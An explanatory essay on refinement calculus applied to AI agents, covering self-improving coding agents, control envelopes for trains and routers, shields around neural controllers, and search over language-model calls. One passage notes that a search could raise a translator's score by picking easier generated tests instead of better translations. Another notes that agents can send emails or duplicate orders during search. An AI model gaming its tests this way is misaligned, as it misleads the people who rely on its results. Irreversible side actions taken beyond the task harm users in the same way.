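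After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These results measure the actual agent, including any confusion its new tools cause. But a higher average doesn't show that the new agent can solve every task the old one could, as refinement would require. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that scores better on coding tests is better at improving its own code.

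The system keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, whether or not it is better than the last one, and even low-scoring agents have some chance of producing the next one. Zhang and colleagues found that this worked better than always building on the latest agent. An agent that has lost some ability can still lead to a better one later, but a rule that accepts only refinements would reject it.

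Other systems judge versions by more than their own scores. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of a *clade*, a version together with its descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that keeps the code and test results of many versions in a family tree and draws on comparisons when an agent edits itself. Earlier systems typically based each edit on one agent's attempt at one task.

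*Mendel Gödel Machine* also analyses self-improvement with a simple mathematical model. The model represents an agent as a string of zeros and ones and measures progress by how many positions still differ from an ideal string. Correcting one position always helps, whatever the others contain, much as refining one part of a contract never harms the whole. Real agents may not behave this way, because whether a new part helps can depend on the model that uses it, as Zhang and colleagues' example of the confusing testing tool shows.

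## Proving a set of acceptable moves and leaving the choice to a learned controller

A developer who uses a neural network to choose an agent's moves usually can't prove that the network chooses well, and tests cover only the cases somebody tried. The developer can still get a proof by changing the network's role partway through the analysis, as Back and von Wright did with the player in nim. The developer first treats the network as an angel and calculates which moves keep the goal within reach, then treats it as a demon that may pick any of those moves. The proof therefore holds whichever of them the network picks.

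### The router with an untrusted chooser

When the router moves second, its contract is

(y := 0 ⊓ y := 1) ; (x := 0 ⊔ x := 1)

and it can enforce x = y from every state. If the developer simply hands the choice to an untrusted component, ⊔ becomes ⊓ and the weakest precondition is empty, because the component may pick the wrong server. But the calculation with ⊔ has already identified the winning moves, which are those that make x = y. Restricting the component to them gives

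(y := 0 ⊓ y := 1) ; {y = 0 or y = 1} ; ([y = 0] ; x := 0 ⊓ [y = 1] ; x := 1)

The component's choice is now demonic, and the goal still holds from every state.

The assertion in the middle prevents a vacuous win in states where the component has no permitted move, such as during a power cut. The developer must therefore prove that at least one permitted move always exists. Back and von Wright used the same pattern to translate Dijkstra's programs.

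In this example the set contains one move for each value of y, so the component has nothing to decide. If the router also picks one of ten cables, each of which reaches both servers, the set contains every move with x = y, whichever cable it uses. The proof doesn't show which cable is best, so a learned component can pick the one it predicts will be fastest. A bad prediction slows the request but never sends it to the wrong server.

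### When a train may accelerate

Engineers call a set of permitted moves for a machine a *control envelope*. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that calculates envelopes automatically for systems that combine control decisions with physical motion. The engineer supplies a sketch of the controller that lists the possible actions and the equations of motion, and the algorithm fills in the missing conditions under which each action is safe.

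One of their examples comes from the European Train Control System. A train at position p with speed v must stay short of a point e, beyond which there may be another train. In each cycle the controller either accelerates at rate A or brakes at rate B, and it gets its next turn within T seconds. The sketch needs a condition for each action and a condition on the starting state.

The calculation starts with the controller as the angel. One cycle is

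(a := A ⊔ a := −B) ; [drive for a time t ≤ T]

and the environment decides how many cycles to run. The best possible starting condition is the set of states from which the controller can keep p < e however long this continues. The best possible condition for an action is that taking it for one cycle is sure to leave the train in that set. These two definitions already solve the problem in theory. But a train can't use them directly, because it would have to solve an endless game before every move. It needs explicit formulas that a computer can check quickly.

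CESAR gets them by replacing the game with simpler ones. For the train it makes two changes:

1. It takes away the option to accelerate, so that each cycle is a := −B ; [drive for a time t ≤ T].
2. It removes the repetition. Setting the brakes again when they are already on changes nothing, so many short cycles of braking are equivalent to a := −B ; [drive for any time].

A train braking at rate B from speed v stops after v²/(2B), so the controller wins the simplified game exactly when

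e − p > v²/(2B)

This becomes the starting condition. To fill in the condition for accelerating, CESAR works out the worst case for one cycle. In T seconds the train covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches speed v + AT, and it must still be able to stop afterwards. Accelerating is therefore safe when

e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

Braking needs no condition. Suppose the train moves at 20 metres per second, both rates are 1 metre per second squared, and T is one second.

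| Distance to e | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| more than 241 m | accelerate or brake |
| more than 200 m, up to 241 m | brake |
| 200 m or less | none that keeps the train short of e |

The controller now changes roles. In the finished envelope its choice is demonic:

([e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)] ; a := A ⊓ a := −B) ; [drive for a time t ≤ T]

From any state that meets the starting condition, the train stays short of e whatever the controller picks.

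The name CESAR stands for "Control Envelope Synthesis via Angelic Refinements", which can be confusing because Kabra and colleagues give the controller's part to Demon and the environment's part to Angel. Their refinements are improvements for the environment. With the controller as the agent, as in the refinement calculus, each simplification moves the game down the order or leaves it in place:

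simplified game ⊑ original game

If the controller can stay safe in the simplified game, it can also stay safe in the original. The only risk is that the simplified game is too hard, which would make the envelope smaller than necessary.

### How much freedom the conditions leave

An envelope with an empty set of starting states is trivially safe because the system may never start. Kabra and colleagues therefore require at least one permitted action in every state that the envelope covers. They also prefer solutions with a larger set of starting states and, when those sets are the same, the solution that permits more actions.

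A single fallback action, like braking, isn't always enough. In one example, a robot moves at constant speed through a corridor with a bend and can go only left or down. In the vertical part, it can stay safe by going down forever. In the horizontal part, it has to go left and then turn down in time, which is possible only if it can't cross the vertical corridor between two controller decisions. CESAR finds this strategy by allowing the fallback one switch between actions, then two, and so on. For the corridor, a second switch adds no new safe states.

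To prove that the envelope can't be made larger, Kabra and colleagues show that the environment, the other player in the game, can force an accident from every state outside it. For the train, they compare a copy that always brakes with a copy that may do anything, and show that the braking copy always does at least as well. So if braking can't prevent an accident, adding the option to accelerate won't either.

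CESAR found a correct envelope for all eight benchmarks, in 14 to 49 seconds each, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X confirmed every result. Kabra and colleagues tested optimality by hand and showed that six of the eight envelopes are the most permissive possible. The other two benchmarks, a parachutist and a robot called Curvebot, have equations of motion that the method can't solve exactly, so it uses approximations that are safe but may forbid some acceptable moves.

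The algebra limits how far the method scales. A key step turns a condition about every moment of the motion into one about the current state alone, and its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. Simplifying the formulas along the way greatly reduced the time, in one benchmark from more than 20 minutes to 26 seconds.

### Games with an opponent

CESAR handles only problems in which a controller acts at regular intervals and the only decision anyone else makes is about timing. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to games in which both players can control choices and loops, in any order, and the goal may be to reach a state as well as to avoid one.

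Their main tool is the *subvalue map*, which gives each part of the game a condition describing states from which the agent can still win the rest. In the refinement calculus, each condition is the weakest precondition of the remaining contract, or a stronger condition that is easier to calculate. The agent may make any move after which the next part's condition holds.

In the running example, the agent has to keep x above 0. In each round, it can either add a to v any number of times, or subtract 1 from v and then choose a new value for a. The environment then chooses how long x changes at rate v.

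| Part of the game | Condition for entering it |
|---|---|
| add a to v repeatedly | x > 0, and either v ≥ 0 or a > 0 |
| subtract 1 from v and choose a new a | x > 0 and v ≥ 1 |
| x changes at speed v | x > 0 and v ≥ 0 |

If x = 1 and v = 3, the agent may take either option. If v = −2 and a = 1, it must take the adding option and add at least twice before x starts to change. If v = −2 and a = −1, it can't win.

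A map can keep the agent in winnable states and still leave it stuck. Suppose somebody made the condition for adding impossible to meet. From x = 1 and v = 0, the agent could win by adding nothing, but the map would forbid that option, and v is too small for the other one. Kabra and colleagues call a map *inductive* if it also ensures that the agent can win by moves that the map itself permits. For a choice between S, with condition p, and T, with condition r, their monitored version of the game is

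{p or r} ; ([p] ; S ⊓ [r] ; T)

This is the pattern from the routing example. The assertion never fails if the map is inductive, and the untrusted component makes the choice.

Kabra and colleagues prove that a most permissive map always exists, but checking a move against it may again require solving a game. Their algorithm therefore searches for maps made of polynomial equations and inequalities, which a computer can check quickly. It works backwards through the game, calculating conditions directly where it can, but for a loop it has to guess an invariant and then check it.

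The method solved all five of the new problems it was tried on, in 21 to 233 seconds. Neither CESAR nor another tool, NYCS, could solve any of them. In one, a surgical robot has to dampen the surgeon's movements enough to keep a tool on the right side of a boundary. In another, a vehicle on a looped track can never stop, so it has to keep changing direction forever. On CESAR's benchmarks, the new method took about as long as CESAR.

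The method did less well on 25 randomly generated problems in which a quadcopter has to fly past obstacles to a target, solving 17 and running out of time after 20 minutes on the other eight. NYCS solved all 25, but it needs a specific number for every quantity. The envelopes from CESAR and its successor contain symbols such as A, B and T, so one calculation covers every train.

In the highway problem, a car must avoid hitting the car in front, which may brake suddenly. The resulting envelope requires the rear car to be behind the front one and no faster. This is stricter than necessary in real driving, since a car one kilometre back can safely go a little faster. The condition is so strict because the printed model doesn't stop a braking car at speed zero, so the front car can go on "braking" into reverse.

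In 2026, Kabra and colleagues also looked for envelopes for the five problems that GPT-5 had helped to prove. GPT-5 guessed the conditions that are hard to calculate, and provers checked the guesses. They found envelopes for four of the five problems, while the 2025 tool could solve none of them.

### Staying in the set without finishing

A train that brakes forever outside a station stays within the envelope but never arrives, so a developer who wants it to arrive needs more than a safety goal.

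Even when the goal is stated as something to reach, a controller that makes only permitted moves may never reach it. Suppose the agent repeatedly adds 1 to x or subtracts 1 from it, decides when to stop, and wants x ≥ 0. A map that permits both moves from every state is inductive, because the agent can always finish by adding. An angel would do so, but a controller that can choose either move could start at −1 and subtract forever.

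The proof for the monitored game doesn't rule out a component that never stops. In the original game the agent has to stop eventually, but in the monitored game the component controls the loop, so that obligation moves to the environment's side. If the component never stops, the environment has broken the rules and the agent wins, again vacuously.

The wording of the result changed accordingly. The 2025 version describes every deterministic rule within the envelope as winning, which is false for "always subtract". In the conference version of *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) say only that a player who follows the envelope will not lose, and that each deterministic, *finite* way of following it is a solution.

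The developer can guarantee that any component finishes only if every permitted move reduces a variant, as in Back and von Wright's test for narrowing a set of moves. In the example, the developer could use the distance from x to 0 as the variant and forbid subtracting while x is negative. The component would then always finish, but it would have no choice of moves before finishing.

A deadline can leave the component more freedom. Let n be the number of rounds left. The set permits a move only if x can still reach 0 in the rounds that remain after it. From x = −1 with n = 10, the component can subtract 1 four times and reach −5. After that the set permits only adding, and x reaches 0 with one round left. The variant is now n, which falls by 1 whatever the component does. The deadline turns a goal about progress into one about safety, because the component only has to avoid states from which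 it's too late to finish. Somebody has to choose the deadline, and a short one leaves the component little freedom to pursue anything else.

One of the 2026 case studies uses a deadline in this way. A coolant system in a nuclear power plant has to absorb a required amount of heat without releasing too much coolant. A variable in the model counts down the time left, and part of the goal is that the system has absorbed the required heat when this variable reaches 0.

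### Keeping a neural network inside the set

The guarantee applies only to a component that stays in the set, and an ordinary neural network may not. One solution is a *shield*, a small program that checks each move before it takes effect and replaces any move outside the set. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield based on the same train example. A network could learn to drive for speed, low energy use and comfort, and the shield would apply the brakes whenever the network selected acceleration too close to e. The network can have any complexity, since the shield needs only the two formulas and accurate readings of position and speed.

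Another solution is to prove beforehand that the network never leaves the set. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) turn a proved envelope into a specification for the network, then check the network against it with network verification tools. These tools normally examine a network on its own and can't show what happens when it controls a moving object over time. The envelope's proof covers every future cycle, so if the network always picks a permitted move, the whole system is safe forever.

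Teuber and colleagues tested this on networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision. In some scenarios, they proved the networks safe for an unlimited time. In others, the check failed and produced a complete list of the regions where the network's advice was unsafe. Developers can use this list to fix the faults before flight, whereas a shield would have hidden them by correcting them one at a time during flight.

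One tool proves the envelope and another checks the network, so the proof depends on both. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a neural network that controls drug delivery, identifies the link between the tools as a central difficulty. A proof assistant should be able to check the evidence from the network tool instead of trusting its answer.

### When the train differs from the model

Neither method protects against a wrong model. Suppose wet rails reduce the braking rate from 1 to 0.8 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the train then needs 250 metres to stop instead of 200. If it is 205 metres from e, it still counts as safe under the envelope, but it will run 45 metres past e even with the brakes fully on.

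A late decision can do the same damage. At 242 metres the train may accelerate, on the assumption that the controller gets another turn within one second. If a busy computer takes two seconds, the train reaches 22 metres per second with 200 metres left, but needs 242 metres to stop. The controller made only permitted moves, and the shield couldn't correct anything between them. In the contract, the limit t ≤ T restricts the environment, so the proof doesn't cover a cycle that exceeds it.

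A developer can allow for such errors by assuming weak brakes and slow computers, but the controller then has to drive the train cautiously even on dry rails. Feng and colleagues instead have the shield learn how much caution is needed. In one of their models, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the acceleration the controller commands and θ and φ are unknown. The shield keeps a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, and relies only on the braking rate these bounds guarantee.

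Suppose the command is for full braking at 1 metre per second squared. If θ is at least 0.8 and φ at most 0.1, the guaranteed rate is 0.7, and the train needs 286 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.95 and φ at most 0.05, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.9 and the distance falls to 222 metres, so the set of permitted moves grows. Feng and colleagues require that better bounds can only enlarge the set of states that count as safe, so an update never changes the train's current state from safe to unsafe.

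This works only for errors that the model's parameters can represent. The shield can learn the values of θ and φ, but it still assumes that they stay constant and that the relationship has this form. The measurements are also noisy, so a bound may occasionally be wrong, and the guarantee is therefore probabilistic.

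## Letting search or a language model make the angelic choices

A control envelope depends on a proof of which moves are acceptable. But for many tasks people give AI agents, such as translating a program or proving a theorem, nobody can say in advance which moves are good. A computer can still imitate angelic choice by backtracking, as Floyd's converted program did for the eight queens problem. In later systems, a constraint solver, a planner or a language model supplies the options.

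### Learning an algorithm from successful runs

Barman and colleagues use angelic choices only during program development, in places where the programmer doesn't yet know what code to write. Their version of Floyd's operator is called `choose`. Their system finds values for it by backtracking or by using a SAT solver, which looks for values that make a logical formula true. The system then prints the choices from each successful run, and the programmer looks for a pattern in them.

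One of their case studies is Dijkstra's Dutch flag problem. The program has to sort a row of red, white and blue pebbles into that order by swapping pairs. It may examine each pebble's colour only once and store only a fixed number of colours. In the programmer's first version, `choose` picks both pebbles for every swap and determines when to stop. This version has thousands of successful runs on a row of seven pebbles, which show that swapping can solve the problem but suggest no method.

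The programmer then guesses parts of an algorithm, and the system tests each guess:

1. Go through the row from left to right, swapping each pebble with any other. Some runs succeed, and in several of them red pebbles move to the left end and blue ones to the right.
2. Always send red pebbles left and blue ones right, then move on. Every run fails, because a swap can bring a blue pebble into the current position and the program moves on without dealing with it.
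3. Do the same, but let `choose` decide whether to move on. Runs succeed again, and in these the program stays where it is whenever the current pebble was blue.

The programmer completes the algorithm by replacing this last choice with a test for blue and working out when to stop. Barman and colleagues call such steps refinements, though not in Back and von Wright's sense.

A person has to do the generalising because `choose` acts after the input is known and can treat every row differently. *Realizability in Semantics-Guided Synthesis Done Eagerly* (2024) describes the harder task of a tool that writes programs, which must fix its choices in the program's text before any input arrives and so plays with imperfect information. Barman and colleagues' system also tests each guess on only a few inputs, so a guess that passes may still fail on others.

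### Planning before settling the details

Angelic choice also helps with long plans. In the thesis *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, Wolfe says that earning a PhD may take millions of actions as small as striking a key. A planner therefore works with high-level actions, such as giving a conference talk, and ideally checks whether a plan works before choosing the details.

In Wolfe's "angelic" semantics, a high-level action counts as reaching every state that some choice of details reaches, because the planner will choose the details itself. Suppose a robot has to get to room 5, and the action "cross the building" can end in room 3, 4 or 5, depending on the route. The plan works because the robot picks the route, but it would be unsafe if the environment did. In the refinement calculus, this action would be an angelic update, {R}.

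Calculating the exact set of reachable states can take too long, so the planner may use two estimates: a cautious one containing only states it can certainly reach, and a generous one containing every state it might reach. If the cautious set includes a goal state, the planner can commit to the plan and fill in the details later. If the generous set includes none, it can discard the plan along with every detailed version of it. Otherwise it has to examine the plan in more detail. Wolfe also puts bounds on the cost of high-level plans, and the resulting algorithm, DASH-A*, can be exponentially faster than earlier algorithms at finding the best plan that the hierarchy of actions allows.

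### Branchpoints at calls to a language model

A language model may answer the same request well one time and badly the next. *EnCompass* (Li, Solar-Lezama and colleagues, 2025) treats the model's answers as angelic choices. The programmer writes the agent's program as if the model always answered well, and the EnCompass system searches for a run in which it did. Li and colleagues call this *probabilistic angelic nondeterminism* because the options are random samples from the model. Floyd's operator picks from a known list, but EnCompass has to search without a full list of possible answers.

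EnCompass is a Python library with two main instructions. The programmer puts `branchpoint()` where the search may need to try again, usually just before a call to the model, and `record_score()` where the program can evaluate how well the run is going. At each branchpoint, EnCompass saves the program's position and variables. The search repeatedly picks a saved state, copies it, and runs the copy as far as the next branchpoint. Finally, it returns the result of the best-scoring complete run it found.

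Li and colleagues illustrate this with an escape room where the answer to each puzzle helps with later ones. The programmer puts a branchpoint before each puzzle and a score after it, and can then switch between search methods by changing one line:

- *Global best-of-N* plays the whole room N times and keeps the best run.
- *Local best-of-N* tries each puzzle N times, keeps the best answer and moves on.
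- *Beam search* keeps several partial runs after each puzzle and continues all of them.

Suppose there are four puzzles, the model solves each one half the time, and the scores always identify a right answer. A run that tries each puzzle once solves all four with probability 1/16, so at least one of five runs succeeds about 28% of the time. Trying each puzzle five times before moving on also takes 20 calls, but solves all four about 88% of the time. If the scores are less reliable, however, local best-of-N may keep a wrong answer to the first puzzle and never revisit that puzzle. Beam search lowers this risk by keeping alternatives.

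A programmer can also let all the runs share a variable, such as a list of error messages, so that later runs can use what went wrong in earlier ones.

EnCompass is meant for agents in which ordinary code determines the order of the steps. If the language model determines the order instead, there is no separate program in which to put the branchpoints.

### What the EnCompass experiments found

Li and colleagues added search to three agents, both with EnCompass and by hand in ordinary Python.

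| Agent | Lines added by hand | Lines added with EnCompass |
|---|---|---|
| Java-to-Python translator | 423 | 75 |
| solver for grid puzzles | 21 | 8 |
| Reflexion, which writes and revises code | 27 | 9 |

The translator works through a Java program file by file and method by method. After translating a method, it asks the model for a script that generates test inputs and for code to run both versions, then compares their outputs. Li and colleagues put a branchpoint before each of the five model calls in the agent's code and compared six search methods on a program of 622 lines. Beam search over both files and methods did best. Its lead over beam search on files alone could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2), but it clearly beat the other four (p < 0.03). It also did better overall than global and local best-of-16 on four larger programs, at a similar cost, roughly $14 to $39 per run.

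Reports differ on how much search improved accuracy. MIT News' *Helping AI agents search to get the best results* gives a boost "of 15 to 40 percent" across the five programs, using 16 times as many model calls as the agent without search. Caltech's *Helping AI Systems Recover from Mistakes and Find Optimal Solutions* gives a rise from 15% to 40% on several programs. The paper's main text states neither figure. Its chart for the smallest program starts at 40%, so a rise from 15% to 40% can't describe all five.

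"Accuracy" here is the percentage of outputs that match on the generated inputs, averaged over the translated methods. Three of the five branchpoints come before calls that write the tests, so the search could raise the score by finding an easier test instead of a better translation.

The other two experiments measured success separately from the scores that guided the search. The grid puzzles come from the ARC benchmark, in which a solver must infer a rule from about three examples and apply it to a new grid. The agent prompts the model for a rule in words and then for code that implements it. The examples provide the score, and the new grid shows whether the answer is right. The table gives the results for 60 puzzles with GPT-4o.

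| Method | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| one run | 24.0% | $2.85 |
| best of 8 runs | 36.3% | $22.76 |
| best of 36 runs | 38.7% | $95.98 |
| 8 rules, with 8 programs for each | 38.3% | $88.69 |

Most of the gain came from the first eight runs. Branching in two places worked about as well as repeating the whole run, at a similar cost.

Li and colleagues tested Reflexion on 40 hard programming problems. With up to 12 rounds of revision, the original agent passed 38.2% of the hidden test cases on average, costing $0.74 per problem. A search that always continued from the highest-scoring point passed 38.1% for $0.51.

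Asari AI funded the work and owns the code, which Li and colleagues did not release. Of the four authors, Stephan Zheng founded Asari AI and Yisong Yue is its chief scientist. Caltech notes that Yue has a financial interest in the company.

### Strategies, policies and demonstrations

*A Modular Foundation for Building LLM-Enabled Software* (Laurent and Platzer, 2025) also separates an agent's program from the search, using a method called *oracular programming*. The programmer writes a *strategy*, a program with open choices and with conditions that a successful run must meet. A *policy* determines how to make the choices, including which model to ask, what prompt to use, which options to explore first and how much to spend. *Demonstrations* are sample answers, some of which the policy can show to the model as examples.

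One short strategy asks for three whole numbers and then checks them. In the notation of the refinement calculus, it is

{x, y, z := any whole numbers} ; {x² + y² = z² and x + y + z = n}

For n = 12, the model can answer 3, 4 and 5. It doesn't need a special prompt because Laurent and Platzer can show it the strategy's code, which determines which answers are acceptable. They define a good answer as one that leaves a successful run possible, and an angel chooses by the same standard.

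A longer strategy produces a program to meet a specification. The policy supplies the program and then a proof that it is correct, and the strategy fails unless a proof checker accepts the proof. Any program the strategy returns therefore has an accepted proof, whether the policy uses a cheap model, an expensive one or random guesses.

Demonstrations include tests that follow the sample answers through the strategy. If a programmer adds a new question to the strategy, the test stops there and shows which answer is missing. Changing the policy never breaks a demonstration.

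Laurent and Platzer tested their framework, Delphyne, on 124 problems from the Code2Inv benchmark. The task in each is to find loop invariants that allow the verifier Why3 to prove a program correct. When Why3 can't prove something, their strategy prompts the model for facts that might help and tries to prove those in the same way. The baselines were agents in which a model proposes invariants, receives Why3's response and tries again. All the agents received the same advice and sample problems, and could spend up to 20 cents per problem.

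| Agent | Problems solved, out of 124 | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Delphyne search with GPT-4o-mini | 124 | 0.12 cents |
| baseline with GPT-4o-mini | 120 | 1.64 cents |
| baseline with GPT-4o | 113 | 3.19 cents |
| baseline with o3 | 124 | 1.90 cents |

A small model using search matched the reasoning model o3 at about one-sixteenth of the cost. Newer models outperform these, so the ratio may be different today.

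In another experiment, an agent wrote proofs for the proof checker Lean and solved 140 problems (57%) from the MiniF2F benchmark. It then practised on a separate set of problems. Delphyne collected examples and advice from those attempts and added them to the agent's prompts. The agent then solved 148 of the benchmark problems (60%).

Laurent and Platzer warn that elaborate searches need careful tuning, since one badly chosen setting can make the whole program fail. They also see advantages in agents where the model controls the order of steps, because these cope better with unforeseen situations. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues more strongly for leaving control to code, because a loop in a program runs exactly as many times as it should, whereas a model that decides whether to continue samples each decision from a probability distribution.

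### Where search falls short of an angel

Unlike an angel, a search may miss a winning choice. *FrAngel* (2018) presents a tool that writes programs and tests unfinished ones by treating some conditions as angelic. A condition inside a loop may be true or false on each iteration, so 20 iterations allow about a million combinations. The tool tries only a limited number of these, simplest first, and may never reach one that works.

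A language model may also never propose the right answer. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, all 20 of 20 attempts fail about 12% of the time. For some kinds of problem, the model's chance of success may be zero no matter how many attempts it makes.

A failed search therefore doesn't show that success is impossible. In the example with three whole numbers, n = 13 has no solution, because the three numbers always have an even sum. But someone who sees only that the search failed can't distinguish this case from a failed search for n = 12, where a solution exists and the search missed it.

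Search also needs a test for success, which may differ from the real goal. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of test: a fixed rule, a language model's judgement and a response from the environment. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and the test accepts all of these but also 2% of the wrong ones. Only about a third of the accepted answers are then right. More attempts raise the chance that some answer passes, but not the chance that a passing answer is right. Even a perfect test of the stated goal can't detect that the goal leaves out something people wanted.

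Searching over whole runs may also make the environment's choices angelic. Suppose the router must pick a server before the servers settle, and a developer searches over simulated runs. In each run, a model chooses x and the simulator sets y at random. The search soon finds a run with x = y and gives it the highest score, although the router has no winning strategy. The search has effectively chosen the environment's move as well as the router's. To treat y as demonic, it would have to test each x against both values of y and accept x only if both runs succeeded.

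### Moves that nobody can undo

To backtrack, a program has to undo whatever it has changed since the earlier choice. EnCompass can copy a program's variables, but different runs of the translator would still overwrite each other's files, so Li and colleagues use Git, a version-control program, to keep the files separate. Delphyne returns to an earlier point by rerunning the strategy from the beginning with the same answers, so a strategy must not depend on anything outside itself that may have changed.

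Neither method can undo actions such as sending an email. If the agent orders parts from one supplier in one run and from a second supplier in another, it has placed two orders, even though the winning run contains only one. A contract describes a single play, so it leaves out the effects of the other runs that a real-world search tried.

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) limits its theory of tool-using agents to environments where the same action in the same state always has the same result, such as a code sandbox. It contrasts these with live web services, which may answer identical requests differently, and with physical machines. Even in a predictable environment, a program can retry an action only if it can restore the state that preceded it.

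Robot programmers faced this problem before language models existed. The programming language Golog builds on the situation calculus, and its basic instructions are actions in the world. A Golog program can be anything from a fixed list of actions to "while the goal is false, do some action", as *Logic, Probability and Action* (2020) explains. The original interpreter found a complete successful sequence before it performed the first action. De Giacomo and Levesque, in *An Incremental Interpreter for High-Level Programs with Sensing*, call this delay a serious problem for large programs. It is worse if the robot needs information it can get only by acting, for example by looking into a room.

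IndiGolog, an extension of Golog, lets the programmer decide where to plan ahead. As *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) describes, IndiGolog normally performs each action immediately. If the programmer puts part of a program, δ, inside the *search operator*, Σ(δ), IndiGolog first looks for a complete way to carry out δ. *SmartPM* (2018) explains that the operator is needed because a robot can't backtrack over real actions. Formally, Σ(δ) may take a step that leaves the program δ′ to run only if some series of choices completes δ′ from the new state.

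Suppose a robot may go through the left or the right door, each door locks behind it, and it must then pick up a parcel that is behind the right one:

(go left ⊔ go right) ; pick up parcel

Without the search operator, the robot may go left and get stuck. With it, the interpreter tries both doors in its model, finds that only the right-hand door allows the program to finish, and sends the robot there. If the robot doesn't know where the parcel is, the programmer can put an instruction to look for it before the search operator.

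The interpreter can undo moves freely because it searches in a model, but it therefore depends on that model. In De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues' *IndiGolog*, the programmer has to describe when each action is possible and what its effects are. If somebody has moved the parcel since the model was last updated, the robot goes through the wrong door.

The search operator's rule requires only that *some* way to finish the program exists, which isn't enough when the environment can affect an action's result. For that case, Banihashemi and colleagues require a strategy that completes the program however the environment reacts.

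### A checked run and a success rate

If a search returns only results that have passed a check, every result it returns meets the condition checked, even if the component that proposes them is unreliable or adversarial. This is a form of partial correctness, so the search may never return anything.

In the Code2Inv experiment, Why3 accepted a proof for each of the 124 programs. A user who relies on these proofs has to trust Why3 and the specification, but not the language model. Solving all 124 problems doesn't guarantee that the agent will solve the next one. The Lean agent failed on about 40% of its problems, but nobody could mistake those failures for successes because it had no accepted proofs for them.

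Suppose a translator gets 95% of methods right, and nothing checks the result of each run. It nearly always produces something useful, but nobody knows which methods are wrong. If the errors are independent, a program with 100 methods has less than a 1% chance of being entirely correct. The 95% rate may also not hold for programs unlike those in the test.

Testing a particular translation checks it only on the inputs tested. The Java and Python versions may agree on 50 inputs and still differ on the next one. A proof that they agree on every input would rule this out.

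A check on the final result also doesn't cover what the agent did while searching. For example, an agent can send unwanted emails while finding a correct proof. If an action can't be undone, the check has to come before the action, as it does with Golog's search operator or a shield.
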